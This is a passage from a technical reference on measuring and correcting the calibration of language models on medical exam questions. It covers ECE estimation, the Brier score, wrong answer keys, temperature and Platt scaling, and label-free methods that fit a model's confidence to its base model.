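3. For each answer in the fifth part, set s to +1 if the curve is above the answer's confidence and −1 if it is below.
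4. Multiply s by the answer's residual.
5. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average all the products.

If the model is calibrated, the signs are unrelated to the held-out results, and the products average zero. A wrong sign can only lower the expected estimate, so on average the method gives a lower bound on the true error. The curve only has to be on the correct side of the confidence, so even a crude curve can work well. The products with positive and negative signs also give separate estimates of underconfidence and overconfidence, respectively.

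Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 yes-or-no classifiers of tabular data, with test sets about as large as the medical ones. To know the true error, they fitted a realistic relationship between each classifier's probabilities and the outcomes, then drew new outcomes from it. For the absolute error that ECE estimates, most estimators that reused the test answers were too high on 69% to 98% of draws, compared with 13% to 34% for the held-out versions. The recommended version recovered a median of 84% of the true error.

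Ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate as the recommended version in this comparison. Methods that reuse the test answers were better at ranking classifiers by absolute error. Equal-count ECE is therefore a reasonable default for comparing models on the same questions, while the held-out estimate is more useful for judging whether a small error is real. None of the classifiers tested was a language model. Berta and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in a very simple setting.

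#### Testing for perfect calibration

A statistical test estimates how often a perfectly calibrated model would produce gaps between confidence and accuracy as large as the observed ones. The simplest version divides each bin's gap by the standard deviation that its mean confidence implies, squares the results and adds them up. For a calibrated model, this total equals the number of bins on average.

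After correction, the total for Qwen's seven English bins is 28.7. A calibrated model would exceed that about twice in 10,000 tests, so the corrected probabilities are still miscalibrated. Mariya's six bins for Qwen, from 2,464 Arabic questions, total 9.9, which a calibrated model would exceed about 13% of the time. That is weak evidence of miscalibration, but the test could easily miss a small error, so the result doesn't show that the model is calibrated. With enough questions, the test would also detect errors too small to matter, so it can't replace an estimate of the error's size.

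*T-Cal* (2022) develops a more sensitive test based on a debiased squared error. The test assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with the predicted probabilities, because no test can reliably detect gaps between the two that alternate too quickly between overconfidence and underconfidence. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, the debiased error was not clearly related to whether a model passed the test, which is another reason to report both the error and the test result.

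### A perfect ECE from a useless probability

The invented constant model had an ECE of zero, but its confidence was useless. A developer could get nearly the same result with a real model, Qwen, by reporting its average accuracy as the confidence of every answer instead of using its option probabilities. This wouldn't change which options Qwen selects. If the developer computes the average on half of the English questions and tests it on the other half, all answers fall in one bin, so the ECE is the difference in accuracy between the two halves, about 0.015 on average.

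Temperature scaling left Qwen with an ECE of 0.068 on the same kind of split. The constant has a lower ECE, but its AUROC is 0.5, which means it can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The option probabilities have an AUROC of 0.734. Real corrections can also produce nearly constant probabilities, as happened when Jais's clustered near chance.

AUROC can reveal that a model gives every answer the same confidence, but it doesn't measure calibration. A proper score, such as the Brier score, penalizes both constant confidence and poor calibration. Reporting these two measures alongside the calibration error makes a weakness in any one harder to miss.

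### What the Brier score adds

For the selected option, the Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In 1973 Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts. With binned answers, and with acc for the overall accuracy, the split is

Brier = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

miscalibration = sum over bins of [n(b) / N] × [conf(b) − acc(b)]²

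discrimination = sum over bins of [n(b) / N] × [acc(b) − acc]²

uncertainty = acc × (1 − acc)

Forecasters usually call the first two parts reliability and resolution. The split is exact if all answers in a bin have the same confidence and approximate otherwise. The split for Qwen's seven bins on English questions is as follows.

| Confidence reported | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
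|---|---|---|---|---|
| After temperature scaling | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.210 |
| Average accuracy for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.246 | 0.246 |

The constant probability is slightly less miscalibrated, but the temperature-scaled probabilities have the better Brier score because their bins differ widely in accuracy. Miscalibration contributes very little to the score here, so correcting a model that was already nearly calibrated can remove most of its calibration error and barely change its Brier score.

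#### Two versions under one name

Papers on medical questions use "Brier score" for two quantities. The first is the squared error for the selected option only, as above, and runs from 0 to 1. The second is the sum of the squared errors for all options and runs from 0 to 2. In the thyroid question, the option probabilities were 0.06, 0.16, 0.74 and 0.04. If the third option is correct, the first score is 0.068 and the second is 0.098.

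| Case | Selected option only | Sum over options |
|---|---|---|
| C is correct | 0.068 | 0.098 |
| B is correct | 0.548 | 1.258 |
| Blind guess with 0.25 on each option, on average | 0.188 | 0.750 |

Mariya sums the squared errors over all the answer options. A uniform guess scores 0.750 on this version, so Qwen's raw score of 0.806 on English questions was worse than guessing, even though the model answered 56% of them correctly. Its raw score on Arabic questions was 1.025, while the version that scores only the selected option cannot exceed 1. Some software also divides the sum by the number of options, so a paper needs to give the formula or at least the score of a uniform guess.

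The choice of Brier score version can reverse a comparison between models. On the selected option, where lower is better, a calibrated blind guesser scores 0.188. The constant model from the start of this reference, which is right 65% of the time with a confidence of 0.65, scores 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.228. The guesser scores better because its answers are right only 25% of the time, and an event with a probability of 0.25 is easier to predict than one with a probability of 0.65. With the sum over options, the guesser scores 0.750 and the constant model 0.537 (if it spreads the remaining probability evenly), so the more accurate model scores better. The selected-option version is suitable for comparing two sets of probabilities for the same answers. The sum is safer for comparing models with different accuracy.

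### When the answer key is wrong

All these measures treat the answer key as the truth. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer with high confidence looks overconfident.

#### How many keys are wrong

*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reports the most thorough check of MedQA. At least three US physicians answered each of the 1,273 test questions and judged the official answer. The researchers then repeatedly drew committees of three physicians and counted the questions on which a committee was unanimous. On average, 2.9% of questions probably had a wrong key, 3.8% lacked necessary information such as a figure, and 0.7% had more than one correct answer. When only a majority had to agree, the share of questions to discard rose to as much as 20.9%, so the estimate depends heavily on how much agreement is required.

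For MMLU, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had annotators check 100 questions from each subject.

| MMLU subject | Faulty questions per 100 | Of these, wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| College medicine | 4 | 1 |
| College biology | 2 | 1 |
| Anatomy | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical knowledge | 1 | 0 |
| Professional medicine | 1 | 0 |
| Medical genetics | 0 | 0 |
| Virology | 57 | 33 |

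The first six subjects are the usual medical selection, and only three of their 600 checked questions had a wrong answer key. Virology is not in that selection, and adding it would bring in many errors. GPT-4o scored 60% on all the checked virology questions and 91% on those without faults. The fault rates are rough because each subject's sample has only 100 questions. Even a subject with no faults in its sample could have a fault rate of up to about 3%.

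MedMCQA has no comparable audit of a random sample. A physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* (2026) found questions that nobody could answer, including one whose four options read only "A", "B", "C" and "D", but the review gives no overall rate. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, looked for suspicious questions by testing twelve models. None of the models matched the official answer on 48 of 1,000 MedMCQA questions, 42 of 500 PubMedQA questions and 12 of 1,273 MedQA questions. Five more from another set brought the total to 107, and on 94 of these at least eight models agreed on another answer.

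Nananukul and Kejriwal then had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys. It found the key wrong, outdated, ambiguous or open to a defensible alternative for 65 of the 107 questions, but plainly wrong for only 18. It also flagged 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, and none of 60 that every model had answered correctly. The audit concentrated on difficult questions, so these figures are not error rates for the whole benchmarks. Models trained on similar text can also make the same mistake.

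In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions, and on 97 of them neither chose the official answer. This figure also needs caution, because the researchers had picked questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, and the clinicians had trained in the UK, where practice sometimes differs from the American practice the exam assumes.

#### How wrong keys imitate overconfidence

Suppose a model is truly right on a share *a* of questions and is perfectly calibrated, and a share *e* of keys is wrong at random. The key marks the model wrong when the model is right and the key isn't. Occasionally it marks the model right because both have the same wrong answer. If *m* is the chance of such a match, then

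measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a) × e × m

apparent overconfidence = e × [a − (1 − a) × m]

With four options and random errors, *m* is 1/3. The table applies the formula to two calibrated models.

| Share of wrong keys | Measured accuracy, model right 99% of the time | Apparent overconfidence | Apparent overconfidence, model right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
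| 2.9% (MedQA estimate) | 0.961 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| 5% | 0.941 | 0.049 | 0.023 |
| 33% (MMLU virology) | 0.664 | 0.326 | 0.154 |

Wrong answer keys distort the measured error more for the more accurate model, because more of its right answers are marked wrong, and the distortion is also a larger share of that error. Wrong keys hardly matter for a model like Qwen, which has an ECE of 0.386. But the best models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored 94.7% on MedQA, so 5.3% of their answers were marked wrong. If 2.9% of the keys are wrong and these models answered those questions correctly, more than half of their apparent mistakes are errors in the key.

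Sampling error is small by comparison. With 1,273 questions and 94.7% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. More questions would reduce it, but if their answer keys were no more accurate, the apparent overconfidence would stay at nearly three points.

Someone who wants to leave answers unchecked only if they are right 99% of the time can't use MedQA's official key to verify that they meet that standard. A correction fitted to that key would lower a justified confidence of 0.99 to about 0.96.

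The formula assumes that wrong keys are unrelated to the model's confidence, which is only partly true. The Gemini researchers found that their model tended to be less certain on the faulty questions, so some of the error from wrong keys falls outside the highest-confidence bin. A model may also have learned the official answers, errors included, from copies of the test in its training data, in which case some of its wrong answers are marked correct. Gema and colleagues found that on some non-medical MMLU subjects, models scored at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, which may be a sign of memorization.

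The best remedy is to recompute accuracy and calibration without the faulty questions, using an audit that covered every question or a random sample. In the Gemini study, this raised accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8% under the unanimous rule and to 92.9% under the majority rule. Removing only the faulty questions that the models missed would bias the result, because questions whose wrong keys matched the models' answers would remain. The audit by Claude Opus 5.5 mostly covered questions that some or all models had missed. Removing the 125 questions it flagged didn't change the order of the twelve models, but it would make them all look more accurate, and so less overconfident, than a full audit might.

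## Correcting probabilities with labelled questions

A few hundred questions with known answers are usually enough to remove most of a model's overconfidence. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one fitted number and never changes which option the model selects. More flexible corrections can fix errors that temperature scaling can't, but they need more labelled questions, and some depend on which letter is assigned to each option.

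### The procedure

The corrections differ in their formulas, but the steps for fitting and testing them are the same. None of them changes the model itself.

1. Settle on a prompt and a way of reading the option probabilities, then save the log-probability of every option for every labelled question.
2. Split the questions at random into a calibration set and a test set, keeping questions about the same patient together.
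3. On the calibration set, find the correction with the lowest negative log-likelihood.
4. Apply it unchanged to the test set, and compute the ECE, Brier score and AUROC before and after.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random splits, and report the average and the spread.

For n calibration questions, the quantity to minimize in step 3 is

negative log-likelihood = −(1/n) × sum over questions of ln p(correct option)

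This is the same kind of penalty that pretraining uses for tokens. Minimizing ECE directly would work badly, because ECE jumps whenever an answer crosses a bin edge and because some useless corrections minimize it, such as giving every answer the same confidence.

Testing a correction on the items used to fit it can make it look much better than it is. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, corrected Laya, a small model that returns a probability for each option in a supplied list. Their 1,065 test items were synthetic and not medical. They grouped the items by question type and number of options, and the average ECE across the four groups was 0.143 before correction. Two flexible corrections, histogram binning and isotonic regression, reduced this average to 0.000 on the items used to fit them. On held-out items, it was 0.059 for histogram binning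 and 0.108 for isotonic regression. Over ten splits, the two methods averaged 0.076 and 0.074, so the apparent difference between them came from one split.

Khan and Misri used cross-fitting, which suits small sets of labelled questions. They divided the questions into five parts and adjusted the probabilities in each part using a correction fitted to the other four, which gave a held-out result for every question. After testing, one can fit the final correction to all the labelled questions.

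### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, the temperature T:

p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / sum over options j of exp(z(j)/T)

Suppose the logits for four options are 6, 3, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | First option | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.944 | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.591 | 0.217 | 0.112 | 0.080 |
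| 10 | 0.345 | 0.256 | 0.209 | 0.189 |

A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and as T grows, they all approach 1/K for K options. A temperature below 1 sharpens them, and as T approaches 0, the probability of the most probable option approaches 1.

To see how the fit works, suppose the model gives these same logits on each of ten calibration questions. The first option is correct on six, the second on two, and the third and fourth on one each.

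| Temperature | Confidence | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0.738 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.591 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.505 | 1.11 |
| Infinite | 0.250 | 1.39 |

The best temperature is about 3, where confidence (0.591) is close to accuracy (0.6). The uncorrected probabilities are worse than a uniform guess because they make the four wrong answers seem almost impossible. Searching for the best temperature is quick because the negative log-likelihood has a single minimum. Trying 60 temperatures between 0.2 and 20, as Khan and Misri did, is precise enough.

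Confidence can still differ from accuracy after the correction. Fitting the temperature satisfies a slightly different condition, that the average logit of the correct options equals the average expected under the corrected probabilities. Qwen's corrected confidence on English questions averages 0.593 over the seven bins listed earlier, but its accuracy there is 0.563.

#### What temperature can and can't reorder

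Dividing all the logits for a question by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so the selected option and the accuracy do not change.

The correction can still change the order of confidence between questions. Suppose a second question has logits of 4, 0, 0 and 0. At temperature 1 its confidence is 0.948, slightly higher than the first question's 0.944. At temperature 3 its confidence is 0.558, lower than the first question's 0.591. The second question's remaining probability is split equally among three options, and raising the temperature increases all three. In the first question, most of the remaining probability is on one option. A doctor who reviews the least confident half of the answers might therefore review slightly different questions after the correction. This can't happen with two options, because confidence then depends only on the gap between the logits.

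Temperature scaling divides the gap between the top two logits by the same T for every question, so ranking questions by this gap gives the same order before and after scaling. AUROC computed from the gap is therefore also unchanged.

#### Results on medical questions

Mariya fitted a temperature to one half of each question set and tested it on the other half, using 20 random splits. The table shows the raw ECE on the full sets, which differs by at most 0.002 from the average on the test halves.

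| Model and language | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 8.7 | 0.386 | 0.068 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 10.9 | 0.486 | 0.035 |
| Jais, English | 3.4 | 0.242 | 0.042 |
| Jais, Arabic | 5.7 | 0.309 | 0.042 |

Scaling with a single temperature removed between 82% and 93% of the calibration error. Qwen needed the higher temperatures because most of its raw probabilities were close to 1.

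Mariya warns against reading a low ECE as a sign of useful confidence, because Jais's corrected confidence clusters near chance and its AUROC, computed from the gap between the top two options, is at most 0.600. Ranking by raw confidence instead raises the AUROC by about 0.015. On the Arabic questions, Jais's accuracy is only about seven points above chance, so an infinite temperature, which makes all options equally probable, would have given an ECE of about 0.07. Ignoring the model's probabilities would therefore have achieved about nine tenths of the reduction in ECE from 0.309 to 0.042. Temperature scaling also doesn't change Jais's preference for C, because it can't change any answer.

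#### When one temperature isn't enough

A single temperature can make calibration worse if different kinds of question need opposite corrections. Laya was overconfident on 12-option questions, with a mean confidence of 0.947 and an accuracy of 0.722, but slightly underconfident on questions with three to five options. Khan and Misri found that the first group needed a temperature of 4.20 and the second 0.75. Fitting one temperature to all the items gave 2.43 and raised the pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, while separate temperatures lowered it to 0.039.

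MedAraBench could have a similar problem because its questions have four, five or six options, and so could a set that mixes subjects. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy in each group before fitting shows whether the groups need separate corrections.

#### Working from saved probabilities

If only the probabilities are available, raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same result as dividing the logits by T. However, a probability rounded to 0.0000 has no logarithm, so Khan and Misri had to replace such zeros with a small number. The fitted temperature for the 12-option group was 4.20 when they used 10⁻⁹ and 2.25 when they used 0.00005. Held-out calibration barely changed, but a temperature fitted to rounded probabilities isn't reliable for use on the raw logits.

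### Corrections with more parameters

In the table below, z is the list of logits, p the list of option probabilities, c the confidence and K the number of options. W is a square table of weights, v a list of weights and b one or more constants.

| Correction | Formula | Fitted numbers | With four options | Can it change the selected option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | softmax(z/T) | 1 | 1 | No |
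| Platt, on confidence | 1 / [1 + exp(−a × ln(c/(1−c)) − b)] | 2 | 2 | No |
| Vector | softmax(v × z + b), option by option | 2K | 8 | Yes |
| Matrix | softmax(Wz + b) | K(K + 1) | 20 | Yes |
| Dirichlet | softmax(W ln p + b) | K(K + 1) | 20 | Yes |
| Histogram binning | Accuracy of the bin that contains c | One per bin | Often 8 to 15 | Only with a separate map per option |
| Isotonic regression | Non-decreasing step function of c | Set by the data | Set by the data | Only with a separate map per option |

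#### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, as used here, fits a logistic regression that uses only the language model's confidence to predict whether an answer is right. It can stretch or compress the confidence scale and also shift it up or down, and the shift makes mean confidence equal accuracy on the calibration set.

Platt scaling could help with Qwen's English probabilities, whose reliability curve still crosses the diagonal after temperature scaling. Applying it to the mean confidences of the seven bins, with a = 1.4 and b = −0.4, would reduce the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.055 to about 0.03. Because a and b come from these same bins, the improvement on new questions would probably be smaller.

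*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared four corrections on three kinds of confidence. Platt scaling had the lowest error in five of six comparisons, and temperature scaling was the worst overall. On Laya, Platt scaling also had a lower error than temperature scaling when each group had at least 40 labelled items.

Platt scaling keeps the ranking of answers as long as a is positive, so it can't improve AUROC. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues confirmed this on questions about medical images in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026). For closed questions, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE of stated confidence in three mid-sized models from 0.243 to 0.038. The AUROC of Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the three, stayed at 0.600. The improvement in calibration was smaller with equal-count bins, where the error fell only to 0.109.

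This form of Platt scaling revises only the selected option's probability. Suppose the option probabilities are 0.50, 0.45, 0.025 and 0.025, and the correction lowers the first, selected option to 0.35. Dividing the remaining 0.65 among the other options in proportion to their original probabilities gives the second option 0.585, which makes it the most probable. Anyone who needs a full set of option probabilities should use a correction that acts on all the options together.

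#### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling

Vector scaling gives every option its own weight and constant. In the thyroid question, where C has a logit of 3.5 and B has 2.0, a constant 2 points higher for B than for C would change the answer to B. Matrix scaling also lets the logit of one option affect the probability of another.

Dirichlet scaling has the same form as matrix scaling but starts from the logarithms of the probabilities. It is named for its assumption that the probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution for each correct option. Kull and colleagues show that temperature scaling is the special case with 1/T on the diagonal of W and zeros everywhere else. They also note that matrix scaling has slightly more information, because the softmax discards the overall level of the logits.

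The extra parameters can cause severe overfitting. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 labelled images to correct a classifier with 100 classes, for which matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters. Matrix scaling raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%. With ten classes, the ECE was 1.0% after matrix scaling and 0.8% after temperature scaling.

A four-option exam is much closer to the second case. Luo and colleagues fitted three corrections to 30% of their MedMCQA questions and tested them on the rest. The ECEs are in percentage points.

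| Model | Before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 19.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 21.8 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The corrected results varied by 0.3 to 0.8 points between splits, so the differences between methods mean little. The two larger corrections did not overfit noticeably, but they also did not improve on a single temperature.

Penalizing the extra parameters can make matrix scaling less likely to worsen predictions. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, fit a temperature first and then allow departures from it, with penalties that weaken as the calibration set grows. In 1,365 experiments on tabular data, ordinary matrix scaling made predictions worse on almost half the datasets, while the penalized version had the best average rank. Kull and colleagues had earlier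 penalized the constants and the off-diagonal weights for the same reason.

#### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of the calibration answers in the same bin. In the 200-question example used for ECE, every confidence between 0.8 and 1.0 would become 0.70. Every confidence in the two lowest bins would become 0.40, so answers in those bins would no longer differ in confidence.

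Isotonic regression uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm described earlier, which sets the steps from the data. This flexibility is risky in small sets. In the eight-answer example, the algorithm assigned an accuracy of 0 to the lowest confidence and 1 to the highest, each based on a single answer. A doctor using a correction fitted to those answers would see any new answer with a confidence of 0.96 marked as certain to be right.

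Some researchers fit a separate map for each option and then rescale the results to sum to 1. This can change the selected option, and Guo and colleagues found that it tended to reduce accuracy. It can also give the correct option a probability of zero, which makes the negative log-likelihood infinite. In Berta and colleagues' comparison, isotonic regression had the worst negative log-likelihood of any method but was competitive with temperature scaling on the Brier score. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) describes a variant that preserves accuracy by requiring the function to be strictly increasing.

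### Why some corrections depend on option order

Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling all use parameters tied to the letters A to D, as do separate calibration maps for each option. Those letters have no fixed meaning on most medical exams, so the parameters can capture only the model's preference for certain letters and how often each letter is correct in the answer key.

Jais selects C for 49.0% of the English questions, although C is correct for only 21.9%. A constant could usefully reduce this preference, but it would also reflect how often each letter is correct in the answer key. In Mariya's MedMCQA questions, A is correct 33.7% of the time and D 18.3%, so even for a model with no preference, the best fit would make A about 1.8 times as probable relative to D. This would improve results on other questions from the same source without adding medical knowledge, but it would make the probabilities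 worse on questions with shuffled options.

The correct letters in MedAraBench are almost evenly balanced, so a correction fitted to its questions would mostly capture the model's preference for particular letters. Shuffling the options in an unbalanced set before running the model has the same benefit. Even then, the off-diagonal weights in matrix and Dirichlet scaling have little use, since there is no medical reason a high logit for B should make D more likely than A.

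Temperature scaling avoids the problem because it treats all letters alike. If the options are reordered and their logits move with them, the corrected probabilities do too. Option-specific parameters are reasonable for PubMedQA, where the options have fixed meanings. There, vector scaling would need six parameters and matrix scaling would need twelve.

### How many labelled questions are needed

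Khan and Misri limited the number of labelled items per group and checked how many each correction needed to reduce the average group ECE by more than 35%. The last column gives the error with all available data, averaged over ten splits.

| Correction | Labelled items needed per group | Final error (0.143 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 10 | 0.078 |
| Platt | 20 | 0.046 |
| Histogram binning | 40 | 0.076 |
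| Isotonic regression | 80 | 0.074 |

Temperature scaling worked best with very few labels, but adding more soon stopped helping. The exact numbers may not apply to medical exams because the items were synthetic and a language model labelled them. However, the methods ranked as one would expect from their number of parameters.

Mariya's results allow a rough estimate of how the uncertainty in a fitted temperature depends on the number of medical questions. With 1,408 English calibration questions, Qwen's fitted temperature had a standard deviation of 0.23 across splits. The splits overlap, so the true uncertainty is about 40% larger, or nearly 4% of the temperature. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, which implies about 14% with 100 questions and 31% with 20. For example, logits of 6, 3, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 3 give a confidence of 0.591. A 14% error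 in the temperature would change that confidence by about 0.05, and a 31% error by roughly 0.1. A hundred questions are therefore enough to remove an overconfidence of 0.39 but not to make fine adjustments.

Results from small subject-level sets are harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 MMLU subjects, using that subject's small validation set. The six medical subjects have only 123 validation questions in total, or about 20 each. For Llama 3 70B Instruct, the average ECE over all subjects fell from 12.9 to 8.4 percentage points, compared with 19.8 to 3.6 on MedMCQA. Small calibration sets and small test sets may each explain part of the difference. A medical subject has about 180 test questions on average. Even a perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy of 0.8 would have a measured ECE of about 7.5 points on a test of that size, using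 ten equal-count bins. Fitting corrections to 20 questions and testing them on a much larger set would separate the two explanations.

Other medical studies favour simple corrections when labels are scarce. Byun and colleagues tested a three-parameter variant of Platt scaling that uses a second signal alongside the confidence. Most of the improvement came from the first 10 to 25 labelled examples, and it levelled off at 100 to 200. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) corrected the outputs of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states. Platt scaling cut their mean ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, and isotonic regression reduced it less at the same sample size. A correction with few parameters can still leave a large error, as only one of the 16 combinations of model and writing style reached an ECE below 0.05.

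For very accurate models, the number of wrong answers in the calibration set matters more than its size. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 calibration questions. If it makes none, negative log-likelihood is lowest at a temperature of zero, which would give every future answer a confidence of 1. Berta and colleagues prevent such extreme fits by smoothing the labels slightly. Even with 100 questions, the model would get only about five wrong, so it needs many more labelled questions than Qwen does to estimate how often its most confident answers are wrong.

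## Correcting probabilities without labelled questions

A base model is often better calibrated than its post-trained version. Several recent methods therefore correct the post-trained model without labelled questions, by fitting its confidence to the base model's. On MedMCQA, these methods remove most of the overconfidence. They work less well when the base model's probabilities poorly predict the post-trained model's accuracy, as with models that reason at length before answering.

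### How post-training changes calibration

Luo and colleagues measured calibration on MedMCQA after three successive stages of post-training, using versions of Llama 3.1 8B from the research institute Ai2. ECE and MCE are in percentage points.

| Training after the base model | ECE | MCE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 14.9 | 19.9 | 0.237 |
| Plus preference training | 25.1 | 29.4 | 0.282 |
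| Plus reinforcement learning | 25.2 | 30.8 | 0.282 |

Preference training raised the ECE by ten points, and reinforcement learning hardly changed it. The base version of a closely related model, Llama 3 8B, had an ECE of 9.5 points on MedMCQA, while three post-trained versions had ECEs between 16.2 and 23.3. The rise was more gradual in another model family. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 2 7B on general-knowledge questions and found an ECE of 16.3 points after supervised tuning, 19.6 after preference training and 21.2 after reinforcement learning.

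How much instruction tuning changes calibration, and occasionally whether it improves or worsens it, depends on how researchers extract confidence. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) compared base and instruction-tuned models on five question sets, including MedMCQA. They scored each option by its letter, by the sum of the token scores in its text, or by the lowest token score in its text. They measured both ECE and classwise calibration error, which also covers the options the model didn't select.

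With summed text scores, instruction tuning lowered the ECE in some cases, such as Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU, but classwise error rose or barely changed in those cases. With the score of the lowest-scoring token, even classwise error fell slightly for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on two sets of commonsense questions. With letter scores, classwise error rose for every model on every set. Oh and Hwang treat classwise error with letter scores as the strictest test, but it is also affected by any change in a model's preference for certain letters, so part of the rise may not be due to overconfidence.

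Most medical studies use the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters, so their finding that post-training harms calibration is fairly reliable for that format. The base model's measured calibration is less stable, since it can change with details as small as the space before the letter.

### Fitting a temperature to the base model

The method of Luo and colleagues, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), fits a temperature as in the previous section but uses the base model's probabilities instead of correct answers. Let p(k) be the base model's probability for option k, and q(k) the post-trained model's probability after dividing its logits by T. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

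KL = sum over options k of p(k) × ln[p(k) / q(k)]

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The simplest approach chooses the T that minimizes the average KL divergence over a set of unlabelled questions. Only the part −p(k) × ln q(k) depends on T, so this is equivalent to minimizing the negative log-likelihood from the previous section, with the "correct answer" spread over the options in the proportions p(k).

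Setting the derivative with respect to 1/T to zero gives a condition for the best temperature. Averaged over the questions,

sum over k of q(k) × z(k) = sum over k of p(k) × z(k)

where z(k) is the post-trained model's logit. At the best temperature, the logits have the same weighted average under both models' probabilities.

Suppose the post-trained model's logits are again 6, 3, 1 and 0, so it selects the first option. The table shows the best temperature for three possible sets of base-model probabilities.

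| Base model's probabilities | Average logit under them | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 4.30 | 3.0 |
| 0.15, 0.55, 0.20, 0.10 | 2.75 | About 22 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.10 | 1.80 | Infinite |

If the base model also prefers the first option, the temperature fit works as expected. A temperature of 3 lowers the post-trained model's confidence from 0.94 to 0.59, close to the base model's 0.60.

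If the base model gives the third option the highest probability, no temperature can make the two average logits match. An infinite temperature gives every option a probability of 0.25, which makes the average logit 2.5. Any finite temperature gives more probability to options with higher logits, which raises the average above 2.5. The base model's average is 1.8, so raising the temperature always brings the two averages closer.

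Luo and colleagues state that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the selected option a probability below 1/K, where K is the number of options. This claim is too broad. In the middle row, that probability is 0.15, below the threshold of 0.25, but the best temperature is finite because the option the base model rates most likely has the second-highest logit. Their practical point still holds, since a temperature of 22 would bring the probability of almost any answer close to chance.

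One such question can distort the fit for others. Fitting a single temperature to the first and third rows together gives T = 10, which lowers the post-trained model's confidence to 0.35.

#### Why DACA drops disagreements

Even a perfect match would leave the post-trained model underconfident if it is more accurate than its base model. A calibrated base model's mean confidence equals its own accuracy. After a perfect match, the post-trained model has the same mean confidence but a higher accuracy. When the two models select the same option, they are both right or both wrong, so the whole difference comes from the other questions:

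underconfidence = share of disagreements × difference in accuracy on them

For example, if the models disagree on 29% of questions, and the post-trained model gets 45% of these right while the base model gets 30%, the post-trained model's mean confidence will be about four points too low.

DACA avoids both problems by fitting the temperature only to questions where the two models choose the same option. It then applies that temperature to all questions. On the three versions of Llama 3.1 8B in the first table, it reduced the ECE to 4.6, 5.4 and 6.0 points.

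DACA also did about as well as temperature scaling with labels. On MedMCQA, Llama 3 70B Instruct had an ECE of 3.5 points with DACA and 3.6 with labelled temperature scaling, and Qwen2.5 72B Instruct had 3.9 and 4.1. On the small validation sets of the MMLU subjects, DACA reduced the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 23.7 to 8.6 points, and labelled temperature scaling reduced it to 9.7. A likely reason is that a base model's probability, such as 0.6, is a less noisy target than a single right or wrong answer, which matters when there are only about 20 questions.

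DACA relies on an assumption that can fail even when the base model is calibrated. Suppose the base model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.60 and gets 60 right. The post-trained model agrees on 70 of them, and 50 of those are right. The base model's confidence is therefore too low for the agreed answers, which are 71% correct. On the other 30 questions, the post-trained model gets 13 right, or 43%, so a confidence of 0.60 would be too high. The two errors largely cancel in the overall ECE, but a doctor looking at one of those 30 questions would still see a confidence that is too high.

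### Giving disagreements partial weight

*SupportCal* (September 2026) reported a median disagreement of 28.9% between base and post-trained models on MedMCQA, so DACA, which drops the questions they disagree on, discards a lot of data. When the study added disagreements back at full weight, ECE fell until the fit included roughly 40% to 60% of them, then rose. Since disagreements usually raise the temperature, this suggests that DACA tends to leave models slightly overconfident.

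The SupportCal method includes all the disagreements but gives most of them a small weight. It calculates the weight in three steps.

1. Divide the base model's probability for the post-trained model's selected option by its probability for its own favourite. This ratio is the base model's relative support, u.
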